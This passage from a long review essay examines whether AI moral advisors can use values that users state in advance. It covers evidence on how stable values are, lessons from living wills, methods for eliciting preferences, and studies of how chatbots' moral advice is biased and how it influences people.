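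But the user doesn't have to notice exactly when her values change. If her weight on equality slips from 0.6 by 0.05 a year, it takes more than three years to reach the tipping point in the vaccination example, so an annual reminder would come in time. A sudden change is more dangerous, but she is also more likely to notice it. She should state her weight again before the reminder shows her the old number, because people in the choice-blindness experiments often defended whatever answers they were shown as their own.

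A reminder works less well when a value's meaning changes but its name doesn't. Liu and colleagues mention that the rise of hate speech against minorities has changed how people understand free speech. Someone might have rated free speech as very important ten years ago and rate it just as highly today, but no longer think it covers the same speakers. Their setting would look up to date. Only questions about particular cases would reveal the difference, so a list of weighted values is especially likely to miss such changes.

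### A snapshot of someone's values

Giubilini and Savulescu could say that the advice respects a user's autonomy because she chose the criteria. Liu and colleagues reply that the advice would come from an all-knowing expert rather than from the user herself, and would be based on a "transient and noisy snapshot" of her values, so something outside her would be governing her decisions.

A moral value stated in advance may be noisy or transient, and these are different problems. Asking someone several times would reduce the noise, but even the most careful questioning on the first day can't help if the value itself later changes. The evidence on repeated moral questions suggests that answers are quite noisy over a week or two and that values also change over years, though how much is less certain.

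An out-of-date picture of a person's values doesn't obviously take away her autonomy. A friend who gives her advice also works from an old and imperfect idea of what she cares about, and so does she when she relies on her memory of what she decided last year. The friend is safer because he notices when she looks unhappy with his advice, and she can ask him why he gave it. If software shows her only a recommendation, she has neither safeguard. If it also shows that it chose programme B because she set equality at 0.6, she can at least see which old answer she is relying on.

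Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, worry that someone who follows advice without understanding the reasons for it gets no practice in moral judgment, and will be no better at it when the software stops working. This problem would remain even if the settings were accurate. They grant that advice based on principles the user selected in the past may help her do more good overall, but object that it does little for her moral understanding.

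### Taking or leaving the advice

A user still has to decide what to do with a recommendation, and Liu and colleagues point out that this decision is also a moral judgment, open to the same framing effects and biases that the advisor is supposed to correct. They cite studies in which people's willingness to act on an AI's verdict depended on whether it fitted their existing moral and political intuitions. If users accept only the advice they like, the advisor just supports the views they already hold.

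O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, add that the software has to present its options in some order and format, and that the order affects reasoning. A user could enter her values under ideal conditions and still lean towards an option because the software lists it first.

The objection is right about where the final decision lies, but a biased judge of advice can still benefit from it. Suppose someone choosing between two options would, without advice, go against her own considered view 30% of the time. Her advisor matches that view 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers. She always accepts advice she already agrees with, and accepts unwelcome advice half the time. Her error rate falls from 30% to 20%. It stays at 30% only if she always rejects unwelcome advice. These figures are invented, and the real pattern could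 be worse, because the advice she rejects may be the advice that would have corrected a prejudice.

Liu and colleagues also raise the ancient puzzle of how anyone can recognize good moral advice without already knowing what is good. If the user knows, they say, the advice is largely redundant. They overlook that recognizing an answer is often much easier than finding one. The egg shopper can't work out at the shelf which farm treats its hens best, but she can tell in a few seconds whether she cares about the reasons for a recommendation.

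### Commitments made in calm conditions

The discussion so far has treated the settings as reports of what someone values, which can be wrong, but they can also be commitments. A person who resolves to give a tenth of her income to charity isn't predicting how generous she will feel each month, so feeling stingy one month doesn't make her resolution inaccurate. If people construct their values, there may even be more room for commitments, because deciding what to stand for is one way of constructing values.

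Liu and colleagues make a related point about advice. They borrow Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest whose leanings he knows, he has more or less chosen his answer by choosing the priest. They conclude that advice never relieves anyone of a moral decision. Choosing settings is also a moral decision, and people can make it deliberately.

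Emergencies show why it can help to let calm decisions bind later ones. Giubilini and Savulescu note that outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not. They think people failed to apply their own principles about liberty because sudden outbreaks are frightening. A minister who had decided in a quiet year how great a danger would justify a quarantine could have used that decision to resist the panic. But a rule based only on the number of deaths would ignore how a disease spreads. Mosquitoes spread malaria, so confining patients makes much less sense than it does for a disease that passes directly from one person to another.

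O'Neill and colleagues describe a woman called Flora, who might conclude in a restaurant that she ought to be a vegetarian and then order the roast beef because it smells delicious. On another day, her grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken. If Flora has told her advisor to keep her off meat, the software would treat both occasions alike, since each time she wants to eat something her settings exclude. The setting protects a judgment she still holds at the restaurant, but at her grandmother's it fails to account for the cook's feelings, which matter to her and which she has regretted ignoring before.

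A reasonable test is whether the new situation contains a consideration that she had left out and would count as relevant on reflection. The grandmother's feelings would pass this test, but the smell of beef would not. The software could ask her about this instead of guessing. Savulescu and Maslen propose a similar prompt, which would ask a user whether she is about to do something she promised herself or someone else she wouldn't do. An advisor can't stop her ordering the beef, so it holds her to her commitment only as firmly as she wants. Liu and colleagues see the lack of any incentive to follow the advice as a weakness of the design. It probably does make the advice less effective, but it also means that a badly chosen commitment does less harm.

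Calm conditions aren't neutral, though, because a person deciding in advance lacks whatever she would learn from being in the situation. The argument for binding her to her earlier decision is strongest when her later state of mind distorts her judgment and she learns nothing new from it. Many of the decisions people most want to settle in advance don't meet both conditions.

### Consistency and revision

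A user might want consistency for its own sake. If she judges applications for hardship grants, it is only fair to judge the first applicant and the fiftieth by the same weights, whether the weight on need is 0.45 or 0.5. A fixed setting is therefore valuable even if she more or less made it up that day. Consistency matters for the same reason in the studies of stability, where one person's changing answers about kidney patients would have meant that similar patients got different treatment.

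Consistency matters less when nobody is comparing the decisions. Suppose someone who gives to charity every month is almost evenly torn between a charity for refugees and one for animals. If she decides afresh each time, she will end up supporting both, whereas software with a fixed weight would send all her money to whichever charity she slightly preferred. The total of her monthly choices may express her divided values better than a rule does, even though the individual choices look like noise.

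The remaining defence of advance configuration is that users can revise their settings. Giubilini and Savulescu expect this, and would have the software store the revised criteria for future decisions. The software could instead learn from the advice a user accepts and rejects. Liu and colleagues argue that this could make her worse, because the software would drop the recommendations she dislikes and feed her existing preferences back to her, including her biases. Each time the egalitarian with racist intuitions rejected advice that treats an outsider fairly, the software would lower the weight on equality, and it would end up following the intuitions she wanted help with.

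So a designer faces a trade-off. If only the user can change the settings, they will fall out of date as her values change, but if they adjust to her behaviour, they will reflect her lapses too. As a compromise, the software could detect a pattern of rejections and ask her what it means, leaving the weight unchanged until she answers.

### Living wills

A living will states which medical treatments a person would want if illness left her unable to decide. By 2004 every American state had laws providing for advance directives, which include living wills, and federal law required hospitals to tell patients about these directives. Fagerlin and Schneider concluded that the policy of promoting living wills had failed. For the policy to work, people must write the document, know what they will want and state it clearly. The document must then reach the people making the decision, who must understand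 and follow it. They thought these conditions were largely impossible to meet.

Only about 18% of Americans had a living will. In a study of dialysis patients, who had strong reason to consider one, all of them called living wills a good idea but only 35% had one. If people treat moral settings the same way, most users will keep the designer's defaults.

People who do write living wills may choose differently depending on how treatments are described. In one experiment, 201 elderly people considered the same medical scenarios with the treatment described in different ways. They chose it 12% of the time when the description was negative, 30% when it was positive, and 18% when the wording came from a directive already in use. After reading a new description, 77% changed their minds about at least one scenario. As with the prices for the coffee mug, nobody can say what the figure would be with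 neutral wording.

Preferences also change with time. Fagerlin and Schneider report a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which 71% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same, with individual studies ranging from 57% to 89%. They say that nearly a third changed over periods as short as two years. Some of that change must be noise, since people choosing between kidney patients often contradicted themselves within two weeks. The cause makes little practical difference to the patient, because the doctor has only one recorded answer, and the chance that it differs from what the patient would say now is the same whether the difference comes from changed values or from noise.

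Some of the changes follow a pattern. In a study of 18 women in a natural-childbirth class, preferences about anaesthesia were fairly steady before labour, shifted towards avoiding pain once active labour began, and shifted back after the birth, when the women thought about their next delivery. A defender of precommitment can point out that the calm answers before and after agree. But the women could feel the pain they were deciding about only during labour. By the time they answered afterwards, they had experienced that pain, which strengthens the case for the calm preference, unless they had already begun to forget how bad it was. The study was very small, and it is hard to see how a larger one would settle which preference ought to count.

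Illness or disability can weaken or strengthen people's wish to be kept alive. In one study, the desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a stay in hospital and had nearly returned to its original level three to six months later. Fagerlin and Schneider say that healthy people may think they would rather die than live with a disability, but often reject that preference once they are disabled. This second change looks like learning. Someone who has found that life in a wheelchair is better than she feared shouldn't be bound by a preference she stated before she knew that.

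### Treatments and goals

Living wills are in one respect a harsh test of setting values in advance, because they usually specify treatments. To choose a treatment sensibly, a person has to know what it does, and people often don't. Fagerlin and Schneider report that patients greatly overestimate how well cardiopulmonary resuscitation works. Even in Oregon, after two referendums on assisted suicide, only 46% of people knew that patients may legally withdraw life-sustaining treatment. A moral advisor would store the user's values and look up the facts when the user needed them, so ignorance at set-up would matter less.

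People's goals seem to be more stable than their choices of treatment. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six goals at the start of the study, after 12 weeks and after 24 weeks. For each of five goals, such as being comfortable and staying independent, at least 80% of participants gave stable ratings, but only 61% did for extending life.

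Part of that gap arises because nearly everyone thought comfort important, which left little room for change, whereas only 32% to 43% said the same about extending life. If people had answered at random, with the same overall share calling each goal important every time, about 65% would have given three matching answers about comfort and 29% about extending life. After allowing for chance, answers about comfort were still more consistent, but the gap was smaller. Participants were also more likely to answer "don't know" about extending life, the goal that most often competes with the others, since treatment that prolongs life can reduce a patient's comfort and independence. This pattern fits the moderate constructive view, because the frail patients knew that they wanted to be comfortable but were less settled on how much longer they wanted to live.

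Researchers have studied goals much less than treatments. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of work on preferences in the last year of life, found four studies of general goals of care. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) note in *Same, same, but different?* that research has concentrated on life-sustaining treatment for the seriously ill and on hypothetical scenarios.

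The amount of instability reviewers find also depends on how they count changes. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a systematic review of studies published after 2014, counts a preference as unstable if it changed at least once during the study. Under that definition, researchers find more instability the more often they ask. A patient who gives her usual answer 95% of the time has about a 10% chance of counting as unstable if they ask her twice, and about a 26% chance if they ask six times.

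### Choosing who decides

Fagerlin and Schneider do accept planning through a durable power of attorney, in which a patient names someone to decide for her if she can't. That person decides when the facts are known and is able to understand them. This arrangement is also closer to what many patients say they want. In two large American studies, 71% and 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor rather than have their own stated preferences followed. Fagerlin and Schneider say people often care more about having someone they trust make the decision than about which decision is made.

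Some supporters of living wills had meanwhile changed their reasons for supporting them. The bioethicist Linda Emanuel defended the documents as a way to get doctors and patients talking about dying, which would be useful even if nobody followed the instructions. On this approach, the point of asking in advance is to prepare people for a decision they will make later.

Fagerlin and Schneider would still consider a living will for a patient whose condition is clear, whose crisis is close, whose preferences are strong and specific, and who has special reasons to set out her care in advance. These are also good conditions for setting moral values in advance. A Jehovah's Witness who states before an operation that she refuses blood transfusions knows which decision she is making and has probably known her answer for years. Someone asked to weigh equality against efficiency for every choice she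 may face in the next decade has neither advantage.

### Predicting the answer instead

Another response to the trouble with living wills is to predict what patients would say instead of relying on what they wrote down. Liu and colleagues describe a proposed "autonomy algorithm" that would learn from a population's past medical decisions, estimate what an incapacitated patient would want, and give a confidence level for that estimate. Some bioethicists would use it to advise the relatives who have to decide, while others have suggested that it could replace those relatives.

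Replacing family members with an algorithm is harder to defend. Suppose 70% of people with a patient's age and illness would refuse a ventilator. An algorithm with no other information would predict refusal for all of them, and would be right about 70% and wrong about the other 30%. A daughter who has heard her mother say she wants every chance to live has the information that the average leaves out. Past decisions also depend on how doctors phrased the question. If the wording can move the share of people choosing a treatment from 12% to 30%, an algorithm trained on their choices will reflect the hospital's usual wording as well as the patients' wishes.

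Personalized predictors would meet some of these objections by learning from material about the individual patient, but someone must still decide which preference to predict. If a patient's wish for treatment dips after a hospital stay and recovers within months, a model trained on what she wrote in good health will give a different prediction from one trained on conversations at her bedside, and both could be accurate. Researchers can check such predictions against the answers of patients who can still speak, but the predictor is for patients who can't, and the illness that left them unable to speak may also have changed their preferences.

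IBM Watson, a system that recommended medical treatments, shows the risk of leaving patients' values out altogether. Giubilini and Savulescu cited it as a sign of what artificial advisors could do, but according to Liu and colleagues, IBM shelved the project in 2020. One of its faults was that it ranked treatments only by disease-free survival, so it couldn't take account of what else a patient cared about.

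### Assistants that remember

Chatbots now commonly let users save instructions for later conversations. Someone can tell an assistant to suggest only vegetarian recipes, or to be honest with her even when it hurts. Users who do this are setting their values in advance by stating principles in ordinary language, usually without saying how much each one matters, and the model has to work out when each applies. Flora's instruction to keep her from eating meat would raise the same difficulty when she ate at her grandmother's, but she could mention her grandmother and see whether the assistant's answer changed.

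The original designers have moved away from fixed settings. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Savulescu, cite Liu and colleagues and agree that it may not always make sense to talk of "true" moral values that exist before people decide. They concede that the earlier advisors would work from static inputs even if users can adjust their values. They think a person's self and values are fairly stable over the short to medium term but change over longer periods.

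iSAGE is a proposed language model trained on material about one person. She would choose the material, which might include her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and records of her behaviour. The model would infer her values from these and track them as they changed. She would still have to configure it by choosing the evidence. If she supplied her essays on justice but left out her arguments with her sister, the model would infer a flattering version of her values.

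Behaviour can also be an ambiguous guide to someone's values. Giubilini and colleagues give the example of an environmentalist deciding whether to fly to see her distant family. If she flies every Christmas, a model might infer that family matters more to her than the climate. She might agree, or she might say that she gives in every year and wishes she didn't. Her flight records are the same in both cases, so the model would need her to say which is true.

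Giubilini and colleagues admit they are uncertain whether language models can provide this kind of insight. They find some encouragement in a study by Dong and others, in which models judged users' preferences from short descriptions of the users and were right more than 80% of the time when they were confident. That shows some skill at reading a description, but it doesn't show whether a user who sets her values in March will agree in September with advice based on them.

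Researchers following users over those months should collect each user's own judgments before showing them the assistant's. To interpret how often the two agree, they would need two baselines. The first is how often the same users agree with themselves when they judge a case twice, since no assistant should be expected to match them better than that. The second is how often users agree with an assistant that uses an average user's settings. If an assistant using a person's own stated values does no better, asking for those values didn't improve it.

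The study would also need a group who entered their values and then got no advice. O'Neill and colleagues worry that people who deliberate with such a system may change less over time than they otherwise would. If so, their later judgments could match their settings because the assistant had reminded them of those settings for six months.

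## Ways of asking that help people form their values

An assistant that asks a user about her values may change them. On the constructive view this is hard to avoid, because the question partly shapes her answer. Some decision researchers concluded that whoever asks should stop trying to be neutral and should openly help people work out what they value. They developed the idea mainly for public policy on subjects such as pollution and energy. Computer scientists have since tried to automate the questions.

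### The case for helping

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein argued against the assumption that careful questions neutrally bring out opinions people already hold, in a 1980 chapter reprinted as *Knowing What You Want* (1988). When people don't know what they want, the questioner can distort their answers in three ways. A confusing question adds random error, and a hint about the correct answer adds systematic error. A question can also suggest that people's opinions are clearer than they are, which makes their answers too extreme. If a form makes the egg shopper rate animal welfare from 0 to 100, she may type 85 and come away thinking she has a precise opinion.

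*Measuring Labile Values* recommends an interactive procedure instead, in which the questioner acknowledges helping to create the values and may give people analytical tools to help them judge. For instance, an interviewer could ask the shopper how much extra she would pay for free-range eggs, then ask which carton she would pick at various prices, and tell her if the answers conflict. The shopper could then change one of her answers or explain why they are compatible. Even when the procedure is carried out with the greatest care, some people's values will remain inconsistent, and they may have to admit that they don't know what they want and act accordingly, perhaps by avoiding choices they can't reverse.

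### Putting a price on a polluted lake

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) turned the idea into a method in *Valuing Environmental Resources*. American law can make a polluter pay for damage to natural resources, so someone has to put a monetary value on dead fish and spoiled beaches. Economists often do this by asking a sample of the public how much they would pay to prevent the damage. Gregory and colleagues think people care strongly about such things but have no monetary value for them in mind.

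Their best evidence is an earlier study in which people compared the seriousness of deaths from various causes with a standard loss to society. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the standard and the second group at 0.89 times, so the same death was worth $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. Yet the groups agreed closely about which deaths were worse, with a correlation of 0.94 across 34 causes, so people seem to have had settled opinions about the order of the deaths but not about their dollar value.

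Asking what people would pay also raises the question of who should pay. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents refused to name a sum or said zero, although their other answers showed that they valued cleaner air highly. Someone who thinks the polluter should pay has a good reason to say zero.

Gregory and colleagues want the designer of a survey to work like an architect putting up a sound building, and not like an archaeologist digging for one. They propose four steps:

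1. An analyst asks experts what the pollution did and asks the people affected which of its effects matter to them. Between three and ten groups, each of three to seven people, arrange these concerns in a tree. "Effects on commerce" might branch into house prices and tourism, and every branch ends in something measurable, such as dead fish per acre of beach.
2. The groups score each measure from 0 to 100 over a fixed range, and say how much each range matters compared with the others.
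3. The analyst adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into dollars, using an item with both a known score and a known price, such as a ton of fish lost to a fishery.
4. The analyst varies the scores and weights to find out which of them change the total most.

The second step includes many consistency checks. If someone says that the full range of scale A matters twice as much as that of scale B, and B four times as much as C, then A should matter eight times as much as C. If she says five times, the analyst points out the conflict and she reconsiders. Fixing the ranges in advance also lets everyone know what a point on each scale represents. Users of a moral advisor may not know this when they weight a bare list of values.

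The conversion into dollars is more fragile. Suppose the damage totals 60 points, and losing a ton of fish counts as half a point and costs the fishery $2,000. A point is then worth $4,000 and the damage $240,000. If the group had given the ton of fish a quarter of a point, the damage would be $480,000. Gregory and colleagues advise using several conversions. That would expose this problem, but somebody would still have to decide which conversion to trust.

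The analyst also influences the result. People may want more compensation when a careless chemical company kills the fish than when a storm does, but Gregory and colleagues would leave blame out because it is legally irrelevant to the amount. With a moral advisor, blame may be exactly what the user cares about, and there is no statute to determine what to exclude. When groups arrive at different totals, the analyst can ask whether they would accept small changes that bring the totals closer. This may help settle a lawsuit, but it makes the eventual agreement weak evidence of what each group valued.

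Gregory and colleagues conceded that their method would affect people's values, as every method does, and that they couldn't know exactly how. They defended it on the grounds that it leaves a record, so a critic can check which considerations people took into account. They knew of nobody who had used it to value environmental damage, so they had no results to report. They also expected some people to find it repugnant to put numbers on such values.

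### Energy policy in West Germany

A related method, the public value forum, combines group discussion with formal scoring. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel describe two forums in which selected members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. The participants supplied the values, experts supplied the facts, and a model combined them. The organizers could then compare the model's results with the participants' intuitive judgments.

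The two conflicted substantially. Participants were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so during the forum, moving towards more moderate policies. They also felt comfortable with the procedure, which counts against the worry that ordinary people can't or won't score their values.

Participants may have moved towards moderation because they found that both their intuitions and their scores had missed something. They may also have settled on a midpoint between the two answers, or softened their opinions because they were in a room with people who disagreed. Researchers could test these explanations by having some participants work through the same model alone and asking everyone again a few months later. Cost is an obstacle, though. Keeney and colleagues considered the forum so expensive and slow that they recommended it mainly for small groups of opinion leaders and stakeholders' representatives.

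### What the answers are for

By the end of the 1990s there were enough such proposals that Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) called for a "building code" in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*. They described faults that can arise while people construct a preference and offered guidelines for avoiding them. They also said the rules should depend on whether the purpose of measuring preferences is design or prediction.

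Gregory and colleagues point out that a survey meant to predict a referendum on cleaning up a lake should include anything that will sway voters, even if it has nothing to do with the lake, such as anger at the chemical company. But a government designing a clean-up has more reason to help people think of considerations they would otherwise miss, and needn't worry if their answers then differ from those of people who had no help.

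Software that predicts what the egg shopper will put in her basket should reproduce the effects of her hurry and her liking for green cartons. Giubilini and Savulescu want an advisor that corrects such influences, so their purpose is design. A personalized model trained on someone's past behaviour is built for prediction, and a developer who presents its output as advice is using the same method for a different purpose.

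### A program that chooses the questions

A forum needs trained staff, but software can ask one person hundreds of questions at almost no cost. Few people want to answer that many, so developers often use active learning, in which the program picks each new question based on earlier answers.

Suppose a program is designed to find how many extra years of life for one kidney patient would, in a user's opinion, balance one extra dependent for another. On the assumption that the answer lies between 0 and 16 years, the user first chooses between a patient with the extra dependent and one who would gain 8 more years. If she picks the patient with the dependent, a dependent is worth more than 8 years to her, and the next question uses 12 years. Four questions narrow the answer to a range of one year.

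But suppose her usual answer would be 10 years and she happens to choose the other way on the first question. The program then searches only between 0 and 8 years. The next questions use 4, 6 and 7 years, and she favours the patient with the dependent each time, so the program estimates that a dependent is worth between 7 and 8 years. One stray answer distorts the result less in real programs because they re-estimate the value from all the answers together, but early answers still determine which questions come later.

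In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters using simulated people. Most of these simulated people chose between patients by adding up weighted features. The researchers compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One selects the pair of patients that its current estimate puts closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks many possible sets of weights and selects the question expected to give the most information about which set is right. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers checked how many of that person's choices on 1,000 new pairs the program could then predict.

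Active learning did better than random questions as long as the simulated people behaved as it assumes. Keswani and colleagues then broke the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | How the simulated people broke it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences stay the same | They changed their weights partway through, for example by dropping every feature but one | With 5 features, the Bayesian method often recovered and overtook random questions. With 10 features and a late change, both methods often did no better than random questions, or worse |
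| The program uses the right kind of model | They followed if-then rules, let one feature change the weight of another, or used facts the program didn't have | The advantage over random questions shrank or disappeared as the mismatch grew |
| Answers contain little noise | They made random errors in their answers, or their weights varied from one question to the next | The Bayesian method coped with errors in the answers, but neither method helped much when the weights varied |

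The two kinds of noise correspond closely to the two sides of the dispute about stored values. When a person's weights stay fixed and her answers contain random errors, she is retrieving stored values imperfectly. When she draws new weights for each question from around a central set, the process is more like constructing values each time from lasting tendencies. Active learning saved effort in the first case. In the second, it did only about as well as random questions at almost every level of noise, and all the methods became inaccurate when the noise was large. So how well the program works depends on which kind of person is answering, even if nobody can tell which from a few answers.

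The simulations leave out the possibility that the questions themselves might change people's preferences, which is important on the constructive view. The simulated people changed their preferences at a time the researchers had set, whatever the program had asked. Active learning favours questions about close calls, and a long run of these could lead a user to settle on a rule she would not otherwise have adopted, such as always favouring the patient with more dependents. She would then answer consistently, and the program would appear to have discovered a rule that its questions had helped create.

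Keswani and colleagues suggest fixes such as ignoring the first few answers, giving recent ones more weight, or letting the model include interactions between features. Most of these require the developer to know beforehand which assumption will fail.

Real people seem to break the assumptions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or otherwise didn't treat each extra unit of a feature as equally important. For example, someone might care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, and a fixed weight per dependent can't express that. Four changed their opinions during the interview. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision. The sample is small,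 and explaining one's reasons to an interviewer may itself prompt a change of mind, but a developer can't treat such people as rare exceptions.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to repeat the questions on different days and in different wordings. Repetition averages out random error, and a user who sees that her answer depends on the wording learns something about herself. But it takes a long time. At nine seconds a choice, the full kidney study took each person an hour and a half for a single type of decision, and a moral advisor would have to cover many types. The average also depends on which wordings the developer included.

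Software could instead record that a person is undecided. Forcing one of the six unsure interviewees to pick a patient produces an answer that looks just like a firm conviction. An "I can't decide" button would be easy to add, and letting people give a range of weights would be only a little harder. But people are poor judges of how settled their views are, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers were. Treating a user as undecided when her answers change between wordings, even if she says she is confident, would be safer, but that again requires asking each question more than once. Someone still has to get the kidney when the user is undecided, so the software needs a rule for such cases, and choosing that rule is another moral decision.

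Asking the user at the time of use means no one has to guess what she would think later, and the software needs to determine only the weights that matter for her current choice. But she loses the calm and consistency of deciding in advance, and this approach can't help a patient who can no longer speak.

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a fourth remedy in 2020. Their Socratic assistant would be software that questions a user about her reasons, points out gaps in her evidence and logic, and leaves the conclusion to her. Unlike an advisor with fixed settings, it gives her practice in moral reasoning and doesn't need to know her values in advance. But using it takes time and attention, which she may not have in a supermarket. The order of its questions might also affect her conclusion. If she approves of throwing the switch but not of pushing the man, the assistant can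 fairly ask how the two acts differ, which invites her to find a distinction, or why she would let five people die in the footbridge case, which invites her to drop her objection.

### Which way the helper leans

How much a helper matters depends partly on how easily people follow the helper's advice. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four studies of advice on moral decisions, labelled as coming from an AI or a person. In nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others, advice to follow moral rules made people more likely to do so, while advice to save the greater number had little effect. In twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice changed what people decided. In a third study, people received advice from a human and an AI at once. When the two disagreed, people based their decisions on what each recommended and how helpful it seemed, and didn't consistently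 side with either.

The fourth study is closest to the situation of someone who has already stated her values, because participants decided, received advice, and decided again. They were substantially less likely to keep their first decision when the advice opposed it, especially if they had chosen to sacrifice someone for the greater good or if the dilemma was an everyday one. In all four studies, advice from the AI influenced participants about as much as advice from a person.

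Wolff concludes that people use advice to save effort. But in the first study the advice came with an explanation, so it may have given people a good reason they hadn't considered. People changed their minds more readily when they found the advice helpful, which fits either account. A better test would give some people sound reasons and others weak ones of the same length. If both groups changed their views equally, they probably weren't weighing the reasons. Wolff also studied recommendations rather than open questions, so a Socratic assistant might influence people less.

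Influence of this kind is more worrying if the helper has biases of its own. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on experiments by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder that compared chatbots with people. In the first, four language models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than the people. In the dilemmas, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

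The models also tended to answer "no", however the question was worded. Suppose a user is thinking of reporting a colleague for fraud. If she asks whether she should report him, the preference for inaction and the preference for "no" both count against it. If she asks whether she should keep quiet, the two preferences conflict, because inaction now means answering "yes". She could therefore get opposite advice by changing the question. The human participants showed no such preference for "no". The pattern held in a second experiment with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from an internet forum.

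A final experiment compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1. The version its developers had tuned to be a good chatbot had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version without that tuning or in one that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier's explanation is that developers train chatbots on what companies and users consider good behaviour, and people who rate answers one at a time won't notice that the answers are inconsistent with each other.

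Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The models in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's comparison, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old, and newer models may have different or weaker biases. Testing a current model is fairly easy, because a program can put every question to it in both forms. An assistant could do the same before answering a user, and tell her when the two answers differ.

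Wolff found that people follow AI advice, and Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that some AI advice depends on how the question is worded. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest a risk that a question's wording will influence what the user decides, but they don't demonstrate it. Maier says his team didn't study how users react to the advice. A user who asks both versions of her question might notice the contradiction and trust the chatbot less.

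### Success without a true answer

If people have no true weights for their values, researchers can't judge a way of asking by how close the weights it produces come to the true ones. Gregory and colleagues instead judge the procedure itself, for instance by whether it separates facts from values and covers everything that matters to people. These standards are sensible, but two procedures could both meet them and still produce different weights for the same person.

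Repeatability is the easiest outcome to measure. A good procedure should give similar results if the same person goes through it again, but a bad one can too, since a leading question may get the same misleading answer every week. A procedure can also score lower on repeatability because it makes people think. The four interviewees who changed their opinions would lower its score, even if all four were glad they had reconsidered.

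Endorsement is a more demanding measure. The researcher shows a person her answers under both wordings and asks which, if either, she stands by. But she may defend whichever answer is in front of her, as many people did in the choice-blindness experiments, so researchers should vary which answer she sees first and check that her verdict doesn't depend on the order. Approval of the helper is an even weaker sign. Maier mentions a study in which people rated a language model's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than an expert ethicist's, but he says this doesn't make the advice sounder.

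Researchers can also compare the values people state with the judgments they make later. This is the natural test for a tool that makes predictions, but it can conflict with endorsement. Take a manager who believes that a foreign accent should not count against a job applicant, but who regularly marks such applicants down. Imagine two programs, one using the rule she states and the other trained on her past decisions:

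| Measure | Her stated rule | Model of her past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Same result when she repeats the procedure | Yes | Yes, because her prejudice is consistent |
| She endorses it after seeing both | Yes | No |
| Agreement with her later decisions (invented figures) | 75% | 90% |

If later decisions are the standard, the second program is better because it has learned her prejudice. She would choose the first, and so should an advisor meant to help her. But the values people endorse shouldn't always override their later decisions. Someone might endorse a strict rule against lying and then repeatedly lie, without regret, to spare a dying relative painful news. Those decisions are good evidence that the person stated the rule too broadly. The software could distinguish this case from the manager's only by asking each person, and the way it asks could again affect the answer.

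Researchers can measure that last effect without knowing anyone's true values. They could randomly assign people to helpers that ask in different orders or lean in different directions, then compare the groups' final weights. If individual ratings on a 100-point scale typically vary by 20 points and each group has 100 people, chance would produce a gap of about 3 points between the group averages. A gap of 10 would be hard to explain except by the helpers' influence. The test works only if the helpers differ. If two chatbots both favour inaction, they could lead people to the same cautious values, and the test would miss that influence.
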